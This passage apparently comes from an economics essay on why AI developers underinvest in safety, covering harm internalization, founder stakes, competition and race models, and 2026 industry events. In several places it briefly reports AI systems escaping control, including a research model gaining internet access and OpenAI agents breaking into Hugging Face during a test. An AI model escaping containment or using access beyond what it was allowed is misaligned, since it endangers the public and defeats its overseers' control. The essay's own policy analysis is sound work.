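| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

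Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. With the main case's other assumptions, optimal spending is zero if the initial risk is 0.1%.

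The weakest input is the estimate of how much safety the spending buys. Nobody has measured this, so Jones tries a wide range of guesses. His result is best read as an argument that a small risk can justify a very large budget if the money does some good. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he put the right amount at 1% of GDP or more (over $310 billion a year), which he called "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

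Jones's main calculation, which he calls selfish, assumes that everyone spends the same amount, so no one can free-ride. It shows how much selfish people would want a government to make them all spend. That amount is a fair benchmark for a decision-maker who bears the whole loss, though it may be too low because the calculation leaves out people in other countries.

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion without such a model. They consider cutting the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, the same size as the founder's effect in the example. This would save 181,500 American lives on average. At a deliberately low $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion if the benefit arrives in ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year. The undiscounted $1.27 trillion is more than the founder's entire company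 is worth, and an extinction would kill more people than the catastrophe they consider.

### Changing the inputs

Anthropic's value is uncertain. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives a higher figure of $1.5 trillion, probably because it includes shares the company has yet to issue. A company worth that much could bear 30% of the $5 trillion harm instead of 22%. The founder's loss would hardly change, because the extra shares would also shrink her stake. If she held about 1.4%, which is Lichtenberg's figure, she would lose $21 billion.

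Ownership makes a bigger difference. If the founder held 42% of the $1.1 trillion company, as Elon Musk does of SpaceX, the $5 trillion disaster would cost her $462 billion, or 9% of the harm. Her share of the harm from human extinction would still be one in 8.3 billion.

The customer's loss is $6 only if the harm is spread evenly over the world's population. If the $50 billion disaster hit a single city of 8.3 million people, a customer who lived there would lose $6,000 and one who lived elsewhere would lose nothing. Even the customer in that city would lose far less than the founder, unless the company escaped liability. In the $5 trillion disaster, the founder's expected loss would match the customer's $600 only if the chance of having to pay were one in 33 million.

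The founder's decision about extinction is much more sensitive to the assumptions. She should refuse the release if her life is worth more than $200 billion to her, and accept it if it is worth less. If the release instead raised the value of her shares by 20%, she would gain $4 billion, more than the $3.3 billion cost even at an elasticity of 1. If she kept her promise to give most of her shares away, a 1% rise would bring her only $40 million to spend on herself.

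The risk a founder would accept also depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its appeal to her. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes an earlier calculation of how much extinction risk people should accept in return for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. The acceptable risk was 33% if extra wealth loses its appeal slowly, and 2% or less if it loses its appeal faster. He suggests that entrepreneurs may not be very averse to risk, which would put them closer to the 33% figure than most of their customers are.

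## Can a worried seller make up for indifferent customers?

In the $5 trillion disaster, the $1.1 trillion company would bear up to 22% of the harm. How much will it spend on safety to avoid that loss? Rewards for outpacing rivals can weaken this motive, but we leave them out at first to make its effect easier to see.

### When the next dollar isn't worth it

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to spend one more dollar on safety. It can get money back in two ways. Customers may pay more for a safer product, and the company avoids its own share of whatever harm the dollar prevents. A self-interested developer therefore keeps spending until:

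**$1 = what customers will pay for the extra safety + internalized share × harm avoided**

If customers pay nothing for safety, a developer stops spending on it once another dollar would prevent less than $1 of the harm the developer itself bears. A developer that bears 22% of the total harm stops when another dollar would prevent less than about $4.50 of it, and one that bears 0.4% stops at $250. A developer that bore all of the harm would keep spending until another dollar prevented only $1 of harm.

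To see how much risk this leaves, imagine a 10% chance of the $5 trillion disaster, and suppose every $1 billion of safety effort halves whatever risk remains. The company's share falls from 22% to 2.2% if it has only a 10% chance of paying, and a developer worth $20 billion bears at most 0.4%. If customers contribute nothing, the results are:

| Share of the harm | Stops when a dollar avoids less than | Total spending | Remaining risk |
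|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $8.4 billion | 0.03% |
| 22% | $4.50 | $6.3 billion | 0.13% |
| 2.2% | $45 | $2.9 billion | 1.3% |
| 0.4% | $250 | $0.5 billion | 7.2% |

The $20 billion developer's share is 33 million times the customer's, yet it leaves almost three quarters of the risk in place. The developer's share should be judged by how far it falls short of 100%, because the customer's share is practically zero and makes any comparison with it misleading. In this example, a developer with half the share leaves twice the risk.

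The 22% row looks fairly reassuring only because safety is so cheap in this example. If halving the risk cost $50 billion, a developer that bore all of the harm would spend $140 billion and cut the risk to 1.4%. A developer that bore 22% of the harm would spend $30 billion and stop at 6.6%. Bearing part of the harm gives a developer enough reason to buy cheap precautions, but often not expensive ones that are still worth the money.

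Customers can help without paying the full cost of safety work. If they covered 50 cents of each dollar spent on it, perhaps because the same work made the product more reliable, the figure at which the developer stops would halve, and so would the remaining risk in the table.

A little concern for strangers can also greatly reduce the risk. If the $20 billion developer counted each dollar of harm to others as a 10-cent loss of its own, it would stop at about $10 instead of $250, and the remaining risk would fall from 7.2% to 0.3%. The same concern would move the $1.1 trillion company only from $4.50 to about $3.40, because it already has much more at stake.

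The company's owners gain from making a disaster less likely, but they gain from making it smaller only if the harm falls below what the company is worth. An emergency system that limited a $5 trillion disaster to $3 trillion would save the public $2 trillion, but the company would be bankrupt either way, so fear of losing money gives it no reason to build one.

### Who pays for safety that customers ignore

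If safety work adds $2 a month to the cost of a subscription and customers value it at $2, the developer can raise its price by that amount without losing customers. If customers don't value it, some will leave when the price goes up, so the developer's owners bear at least part of the cost through lower profits. A law that imposed the same cost on every developer would let them all raise prices, and customers would then pay much of it. This is one reason a worried seller might ask for regulation.

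A leading developer could afford to spend a good deal. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, or a profit of about $1.8 billion. At that rate, the $6.3 billion in the table would take around ten months of profit, or about 5% of the company's cash. But Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so it may have less money to spare than its cash balance suggests.

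The founder bears 0.4% of the $5 trillion harm but, because she owns 1.8% of the company, pays only 1.8 cents of each dollar it spends. She would therefore want the company to spend more than $250 on safety. If she considered only money, she would choose the same $4.50 as any other owner, because her financial loss and her share of the safety bill are both 1.8% of the company's.

Her fear of death is different because she doesn't share the loss of her own life with the other shareholders. An earlier estimate put the cost to her of a 0.1-percentage-point extinction risk at $5.8 million, if the value of her life rises with the square root of her wealth. If she could make the company pay to remove that risk, she would approve up to $320 million, because her share of the bill would be $5.8 million. That is far more than she would spend by herself, though still very little to prevent an expected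 8.3 million deaths.

The other owners may object to that use of their money, but Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some protection. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) says the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. This duty allows directors to count harm to strangers, but it doesn't specify whether they should count a dollar of that harm as 50 cents or as 5 cents.

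### What OpenAI researchers expected in 2019

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI companies have the usual commercial reasons to make safe products (sales, lawsuits and regulation), but that these seemed weaker than in other industries. They argued that a company might never recover the cost of safety work through higher sales or fewer lawsuits, and that customers would struggle to judge a complex model, much as airline passengers can't check a plane's software.

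They gave the example of a faulty brake part that led to a recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens in 2018. Unlike the pizza parlor's customers, drivers have a selfish reason to want the danger to pedestrians fixed, because bad brakes endanger drivers too.

Askell and colleagues mostly treated companies as if they cared only about profit, but they called this a worst case and didn't find it plausible. They pointed out that companies are run by people, who care whom they harm. They also warned that treating companies as purely profit-driven could help make them so. Their argument doesn't settle how long people's concern about harm lasts once their company has to compete.

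### Does competition wear down a seller's concern?

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), the economist Andrei Shleifer argues that it often does. He treats good conduct as something business owners buy, and buy more of when they are richer. If one shoemaker hires children and cuts its prices, its rivals have to cut theirs. Their incomes fall, so they are willing to give up less to avoid hiring children, and the practice can spread without anyone becoming greedier.

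He thought that protests could influence Nike, which earns extra profit from its brand, but would have little effect on a firm that was barely surviving. The leading AI developers currently look more like Nike. By his argument, they would spend less on safety if competition cut their profit margins.

Shleifer was more optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and richer people demand better conduct from companies and governments. Such long-run improvement is of little help if the harm could come within a few years and be irreversible.

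Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, reach a different conclusion. In their model, a seller chooses a price and a level of ethical conduct, *a*, and settles on the level where:

**αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)**

*W′* is the good done by slightly better conduct, and *α* is the weight the seller puts on that good. *c′* is the extra cost of the better conduct per unit sold, and *φ′* is how much less customers value the product because of that conduct. If customers like the better conduct, *φ′* is negative. The equation is the earlier rule applied to one unit of the product, with the seller's concern in place of its share of the harm. It does not depend on how many rivals the seller has.

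Suppose a safeguard makes a subscription worth $1 a month less to customers. A developer with little competition earns $20 a month from each customer and would lose 5% of them, so the safeguard costs it $1 a month per original customer. A developer with fierce competition would lose half its customers, but it earns only $2 a month from each, so the cost is again $1. Competition makes customers easier to lose but less profitable, and in the model the two effects cancel exactly.

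The result needs three assumptions:

- Sellers can adjust their prices freely.
- A seller's concern about its own conduct grows in proportion to how much it sells.
- The cost of better conduct also grows in proportion to sales.

The assumptions about sales fit a factory that pollutes a little with each shirt it makes, but they don't fit an AI catastrophe well. Testing a model costs about the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million, and a model can escape during a test before it has any customers. But if neither the cost nor the risk depends on sales, the number of customers again makes no difference as long as they are indifferent to safety. So I think this objection weakens the result less than it first appears to.

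The bigger problem is that *α* stays fixed. That is reasonable if *α* reflects a founder's conscience, but not if it reflects a company's fear of losing money, because a company has less to lose when its profits fall. If competition halved the developer's value to $550 billion, its share of the $5 trillion harm would fall from 22% to 11%, and the developer would stop at $9 instead of $4.50. Shleifer's pessimism therefore seems right about financial self-interest, even if competition doesn't weaken conscience.

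Customers also have to see what each company does. *Do market forces erode moral actions?* (Baland and Ferroni, 2026) includes a version of the model in which customers know only how the industry behaves on average. Suppose there are five developers, and customers would pay $10 more a year for a certain improvement in safety. If one developer makes the improvement, the average rises by only a fifth as much, so all five can charge $2 more, including the four that did nothing. More competitors then mean less safety, because each keeps a smaller share of the reward for its own improvements. But if customers wouldn't pay for safety anyway, there is no reward to share, and Baland and Ferroni find that competition again makes no difference.

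### When the most careful seller can't break even

Dewatripont and Tirole make an exception for highly ethical sellers. Suppose two developers each spend $15 a month to serve a customer, and one adds safeguards that make its product worth $5 less to customers. If competition pushes the careless developer's price down to $15, the careful one can charge only $10 and loses $5 a month on each customer. Unless somebody funds those losses, it has to relax its safeguards or close.

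As competition becomes extreme in their model, every seller, including nonprofits, behaves like the least ethical for-profit seller. This happens only if customers prefer the less ethical product. Customers who merely ignore safety wouldn't cause it in the same way, though a careful developer would still have to cover its extra costs.

Some AI customers prefer fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon dispute showed. For now, the leading developers' products differ enough that they don't have to sell at cost, and a developer with an 11% margin can afford to act on some principles. Dewatripont and Tirole cite hospitals as a warning of what can happen later. Nonprofit hospitals that faced more competition from for-profit ones gave financial results more weight when paying and replacing their managers.

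A seller can also become less concerned about doing harm if it expects someone else to do it anyway. In an experiment that Dewatripont and Tirole describe, people could take €10 or give it up to save a mouse. Many more took the money when they decided in groups of eight, and the mouse could survive only if all eight gave it up, than when they decided alone. Each person in a group could reasonably think that giving up the money wouldn't save the mouse.

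### Anthropic holds back a model

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. The danger was at least partly real, and not just marketing. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

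Concern for others is a plausible explanation, since many of the people hackers might have attacked weren't Anthropic's customers. Liability is also plausible, since a company that had warned of a model's hacking ability and then sold it to everyone would have struggled to persuade a court that it took reasonable care. Regulation probably mattered less, because there was little of it.

Commercial interest could also explain the restriction, which kept the model in the news and gave access to organizations that might later pay for it. On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction shows that a developer will give up roughly two months of wider sales when the danger is obvious and near, a trade that a developer with a modest share of the harm should accept.

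### OpenAI stops training

OpenAI made a different sacrifice that autumn, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now runs frontier training without live internet access and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

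Self-interest alone could justify the pause. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion that November. If the pause cost $1 billion, which is only a guess, it was worth it to the owners as long as it cut the chance of losing the whole company by more than 1 in 1,250. After the Hugging Face break-in, a reduction of that size may have seemed easy to achieve.

OpenAI also had legal reasons to look careful, and California sued it less than two months after the pause began. Customers probably had little to do with the pause, since it affected models in development, not the products they were using. For the same reason, it was cheaper than withdrawing a product. The pause is decent evidence that OpenAI will stop for a few days after a scare, and the owners' financial stake is enough to explain it.

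### Anthropic lets outsiders check its work

In August 2026, Anthropic published one of its reports on how dangerous it thinks its models are. A blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological weapons, which it hadn't noticed earlier. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another disclosure, of unmonitored and unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources.

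Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

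Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. That counts in its favor, since a company that cared only about its image could have suppressed the criticism less than a week before it filed to sell shares. But a veto would have looked terrible if it had leaked, and investors and business customers may trust a company more if it can take criticism.

METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was harder to interpret. It drew on much more confidential material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. A company would do that whether it feared a dangerous race or wanted to protect trade secrets.

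In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic had updated that threshold since its previous report, in February. METR had reviewed the February report too, concluding in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

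In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's, whether or not other companies did the same. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, METR shares a research center with some of them, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR's willingness to publish criticism partly answers the worry about independence, but not the worry about authority, because METR can tell the public that a safeguard is weak but can't make Anthropic pay for a better one.

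### How much risk do developers say they accept?

We could judge a developer's concern more directly if it said how much risk it was willing to impose. Engineers state such limits for bridges. An AI company might, for example, promise to keep the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster below 1 in 10,000.

Developers rarely get close to that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risk against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

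The low scores partly reflect a young field and a demanding standard, and a company may be more careful in practice than on paper. But inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that if each company accepts the danger its rivals already pose, they could all lower their standards together.

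More recent documents do the same. In its headings, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls expected harm from known misalignment "low" and one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely". Two people could agree with both statements even if their probability estimates differed by a factor of a hundred.

Some of this vagueness exists because nobody knows how to measure these risks well. The law may make it worse. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety policy. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate" than a promise to meet a specific number. A stated number could also be used against the company in court, where victims would point out that it had knowingly accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing them.

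### How much do they spend?

Spending would be another good test, but the leading developers don't seem to publish a figure for it. The closest thing is OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount.

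Even an honest figure would be hard to interpret. Training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count the same work as safety or as product development. It also has reasons to give different audiences different impressions of its commitment to safety. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, as one might expect in a document for investors. A company speaking to regulators or worried employees would have reason to emphasize that willingness.

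We would learn more from the precautions a developer turned down than from its total safety budget. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a measure that avoids $5 billion of expected harm, then rejects another $100 million measure that would avoid $2 billion. If customers would have paid nothing towards the rejected measure and the developer believed those numbers, it was counting less than 5% of that $2 billion of harm.

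## How competition to be first changes a developer's choice

A developer worth $1.1 trillion is deciding whether to delay a new model for six months of testing. The delay would cost $5 billion in sales but lower the chance of a catastrophe that destroys the company by one percentage point, which is worth $11 billion to the owners. If the developer has no rivals, the owners should choose to wait.

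Suppose the developer also has two rivals with similar models, and the market is worth $500 billion to whichever company arrives first. If waiting lowers the developer's chance of winning from 33% to 31%, it costs the owners another $10 billion in expected value. They then do better financially by releasing the model now, even though a catastrophe would cost them as much as before.

Rivals also limit what a developer can achieve by being careful, because it can make only its own model safer. If a catastrophe would ruin all three companies, the two rivals get two thirds of the industry's benefit from the developer's caution without contributing to it.

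*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is the best-known early model of such a race. Several teams each choose how careful to be. Caution slows a team down, and only the winner's caution affects the risk of catastrophe. That risk grows with the number of teams and with how strongly each team wants the others not to win. It can also grow when teams know more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows a rival is close also knows how much it could gain by being less careful.

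### The price of a month's delay

Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. He models three developers during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable.

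The hazard is the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it hasn't already. A hazard of 1% a month gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year. The hazard rises as models become more capable and as progress speeds up, and it falls as safety research accumulates. In Gan's main case, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. Delay gives that research more time, but it also means living longer with dangerous systems, so if the research didn't reduce the hazard, slowing down would only add risk.

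In the contest, developers compete for a prize that only one of them wins, and those who arrive earlier have better odds. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other has a 55% chance of winning.

The hurdle is how much a month's delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe before a developer accepts it. To derive it, suppose that each developer will have a business worth $500 billion if there is no catastrophe, and that the winner will get another $1.5 trillion. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, so each company is worth $1 trillion.

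Under a common rule, all three companies wait together, and each has the same chance of winning the prize as before. A month's delay therefore costs each company only a month's interest, which Gan sets at 0.25%, or $2.5 billion. They should accept the delay if it improves their chance of avoiding catastrophe by at least 0.25%, for example from 94% to just over 94.2%.

In a race, a developer that waits a month still loses $2.5 billion in interest. It also loses $25 billion because its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%. The total is 2.75% of the company's value. Because its rivals carry on, waiting alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by waiting together. So the developer will wait only if a month's delay by all three would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, in relative terms. If that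 chance were 25%, the delay would have to raise it to about 27%.

In general:

**Hurdle under a common rule = r**

**Hurdle in a race = Nr + k(N − 1)p**

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *N* is the number of developers, *k* measures how sensitive the contest is to timing, and *p* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With *N* = 3, *k* = 0.075 and *p* = 0.5, the racing hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%.

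A higher hurdle means a faster race. The table gives Gan's results for four cases, except that the 37 months is a calculation from his formula for arrival dates:

| | Hurdle | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Race with no prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
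| Race in which each developer also counts its rivals' losses from the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Full race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research, but the takeoff still ends within six years because the developers' computing power keeps doubling every six months. A milder rule that delayed the end of the takeoff by at most a year would lower the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

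### Why the contest explains 91% of the gap, or 39%

The full race and the common rule differ by 69 percentage points. Gan calculates two figures for how much of that gap comes from the contest.

The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%, a drop of 69 percentage points, when the prize for speed is removed and each developer counts its rivals' losses. The share of that drop explained by the contest depends on which change comes first. If removing the prize comes first, the chance falls to 12%, so the contest explains 63 points, or 91% of the drop. If counting rivals' losses comes first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the prize then accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39%.

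The answers differ because the two forces multiply. A racing developer gives up 2.75% of its value for each month it waits, and its hurdle is three times that because it counts only a third of the benefit. There is little to triple if the prize is removed, while the prize still matters without the tripling, but much less. The danger therefore can't be divided cleanly between the two forces. Gan also reports the average of the two answers, 65%.

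Either change alone would help a lot, which matters more for policy than the order does. For example, halving the prize's share of the industry's value would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

### Which numbers are assumptions

Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as judgments. He assumes that the prize is half of the industry's value and that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research. He then chooses *k* so that the model reproduces that share of computing power.

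At the assumed speed, a month's delay would improve the odds by 8.3%. Interest and the uncounted harm to rivals explain only 0.75%, so Gan attributes the rest to the contest. Real developers might race for other reasons, such as believing that the danger is much smaller. The 8.3% therefore doesn't measure how badly real companies want to win.

The results also depend on how dangerous the race is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7%, and the contest explains 69% or 20% of the gap, depending on the order. A common rule would still lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, because developers would race at least that fast even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give typical estimates of 5% to 10%, although those aren't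 estimates for a full-speed takeoff.

The number of competitors matters too. With Gan's main assumptions, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers and 81% with four.

Even the common rule gives only the best speed for the developers, because the model includes the value they would lose in a catastrophe but leaves out everybody else's losses. If a catastrophe did $100 trillion of harm and destroyed three companies worth $1 trillion each, the companies would together bear only 3% of the harm. Gan also leaves out what customers would gain from faster progress, so 69 months isn't an estimate of what would be best for the world.

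### What one developer can achieve alone

In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone reduces the chance of catastrophe, though people who work on AI often say this would achieve nothing. If one developer slows to the speed of the common rule, its rivals cut their capability research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve.

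By Gan's formulas, the careful developer would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 1%. Its chance of escaping catastrophe would rise from 25% to 43%, but its expected value would still fall by about a fifth, so a company that cares only about its value should keep racing.

A founder who cared only about staying alive should slow down if the catastrophe would kill her. Developers in Gan's model can lose their businesses but not their lives, so the model doesn't show how a founder would weigh one against the other. It does suggest that the excuse "someone else will do it anyway" is a much better explanation of why a company would lose money by stopping than of why stopping would be pointless.

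Developers could also end the contest by all publishing their capability research immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and in the model they would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they release. Gan also models the hazard as AI escaping control, so he doesn't count people who might misuse the published research.

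### When danger makes rivals slow down

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one speed and keeps to it. Real companies watch one another and react, which can make restraint easier. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is no risk unless a company's models get ahead of it. A disaster may then end both companies' profits for good.

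Suppose safety research advances half as fast as a company that races. A year of racing raises a company's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. If both race, their profits grow by about 10% a year. If both slow down to match safety research, they grow by about 5%. If racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster, the model predicts:

| Yearly risk while racing | What the companies do |
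|---|---|
| Below 5% | Race |
| 5% to 10% | Race or slow down, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | Slow down |

The lower cutoff is the extra growth that both companies get from racing together. If the risk is below it, both companies prefer the race. The upper cutoff is the growth a company loses by slowing down while its rival keeps racing, because its own efforts then add 10% to its profits instead of 20%. If the risk is above this cutoff, a company does better by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing. In symbols, the cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, where *g* is the speed of safety research compared with racing, *α* is the gain from a company's own progress and *β* is the damage from its rival's progress.

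So selfish companies can become careful without any government intervention if the danger is high enough. That is more hopeful than Gan's result, but the danger has to be very high. At a 10% yearly risk, a disaster is more likely than not within seven years. At 2% a year, the companies in this example would race, although most third parties would surely consider that risk intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and they note that companies that also cared about harm to society would slow down more readily.

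Companies may also keep racing if their models are already far ahead of safety research, because waiting for it to catch up would take so long. They may do this even at a level of risk that would have kept them careful from the beginning.

Between the cutoffs, both companies would be better off if both slowed down, but each will do so only if it expects the other to. The threat of a renewed race discourages cheating. In this range, a chief executive's public statement could help both companies slow down, if rivals believed it.

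Secrecy makes cheating more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can see each other's models only after release. A company can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. In the example above, with a 6% risk and owners who discount future profits by 12% a year, both companies stay careful if models remain hidden for less than about three years. With a 5.2% risk, the limit is about seven months.

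This version of the model assumes that a hidden AI system can't do harm until its release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the assumption is already out of date. If hidden systems are dangerous, a company that cheats takes on more risk, which could discourage cheating. But it also exposes its rival to a danger the rival can't see.

### Going first at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that a more severe potential catastrophe doesn't slow the race at all. The paper considers two competing countries, but the reasoning also applies to companies.

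Suppose either of two companies could deploy a powerful AI system worth $300 billion at a cost of $100 billion. There is an 80% chance that the system is safe. If it isn't, each company loses $1 trillion, whoever deployed it. The company that goes second gets nothing from a safe system. The expected results for one company are:

| | Goes first | Lets its rival go first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected prize | $240 billion | Nothing |
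| Cost of deployment | −$100 billion | Nothing |
| Expected loss from catastrophe | −$200 billion | −$200 billion |
| Total | −$60 billion | −$200 billion |

The company expects to lose money by going first, but it would lose more by letting its rival go first. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both columns, so it cancels out. If a catastrophe cost each company $2 trillion instead, going first would still be better by $140 billion.

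The paper gives the name "suicide region" to the range of prizes for which competitors go ahead at an expected loss. In the example, it runs from $125 billion to $375 billion. If *I* is the cost of deployment, *q* the chance that the system is safe and *D* each company's loss in a catastrophe, the smallest prize worth going ahead for is:

| Who decides | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A company that expects its rival to go first otherwise | *I* / *q* | $125 billion |
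| A company that can wait safely and counts its own ruin in full | (*I* + (1 − *q*)*D*) / *q* | $375 billion |
| Somebody who counts both companies' ruin | (*I* + 2(1 − *q*)*D*) / *q* | $625 billion |

The suicide region widens as the catastrophe gets worse. A larger *D* raises the second threshold but leaves the first where it was.

A company in the second row is not racing and gives full weight to its own ruin, but it still deploys too early because it counts the $200 billion it expects to lose and ignores its rival's identical loss. Even the figure in the third row is too low for a real catastrophe, because it counts only the two companies' losses.

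The claim that the size of the catastrophe doesn't matter depends on the strong assumption that if a company waits, its rival will deploy straight away with the same chance of disaster. If the rival would wait too, holding back avoids the $200 billion loss entirely, and a larger catastrophe gives the company more reason to hold back. The paper contrasts AI with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive. Fudenberg and Koh get a different result mainly because companies in their model can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too.

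The assumption may be reasonable in the last days of a race, when a company believes its rival is about to launch. It is much less reasonable when the next big step is a year away and both companies could use the time to make their systems safer.

One of the two remedies the paper considers is a deposit, which a government could require before deployment and keep if the company deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice *D*, or $2 trillion in the example, to make the company as careful as someone who counted both companies' ruin. Neither company could pay that much, and a smaller deposit would help less.

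The other remedy is for competitors to promise each other part of the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 40% would raise the first threshold from $125 billion to $625 billion. This addresses the same problem as Gan's smaller prize. Google already has a weak version of this arrangement because it owns about 13% of Anthropic and would share in its success. But a company that expects to win has little reason to promise a competitor 40% of the prize.

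### Four rivals agree to slow down

The paper also predicts that a limited disaster wouldn't stop the race, because the prize would still be there. The summer of 2026 was a small test of this. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown that September, after the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic and after Jacob Coxon's resignation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's risks more acute.

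Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday, September 12. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all voiced support. So the warning signs changed what company heads were willing to say, which is more than the suicide-region argument would lead us to expect. It is harder to tell whether they changed the speed of the race.

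ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Amodei's plan:

- Every leading developer would give outside evaluators the continuing access that Amodei had promised them at Anthropic.
- Leading developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. The hardest agreement to reach would be a speed limit on AI that develops better versions of itself.

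Anthropic took only the first step, letting in an evaluator, without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. The race models would predict this, because a company loses much less of its lead by letting in an evaluator than by slowing down.

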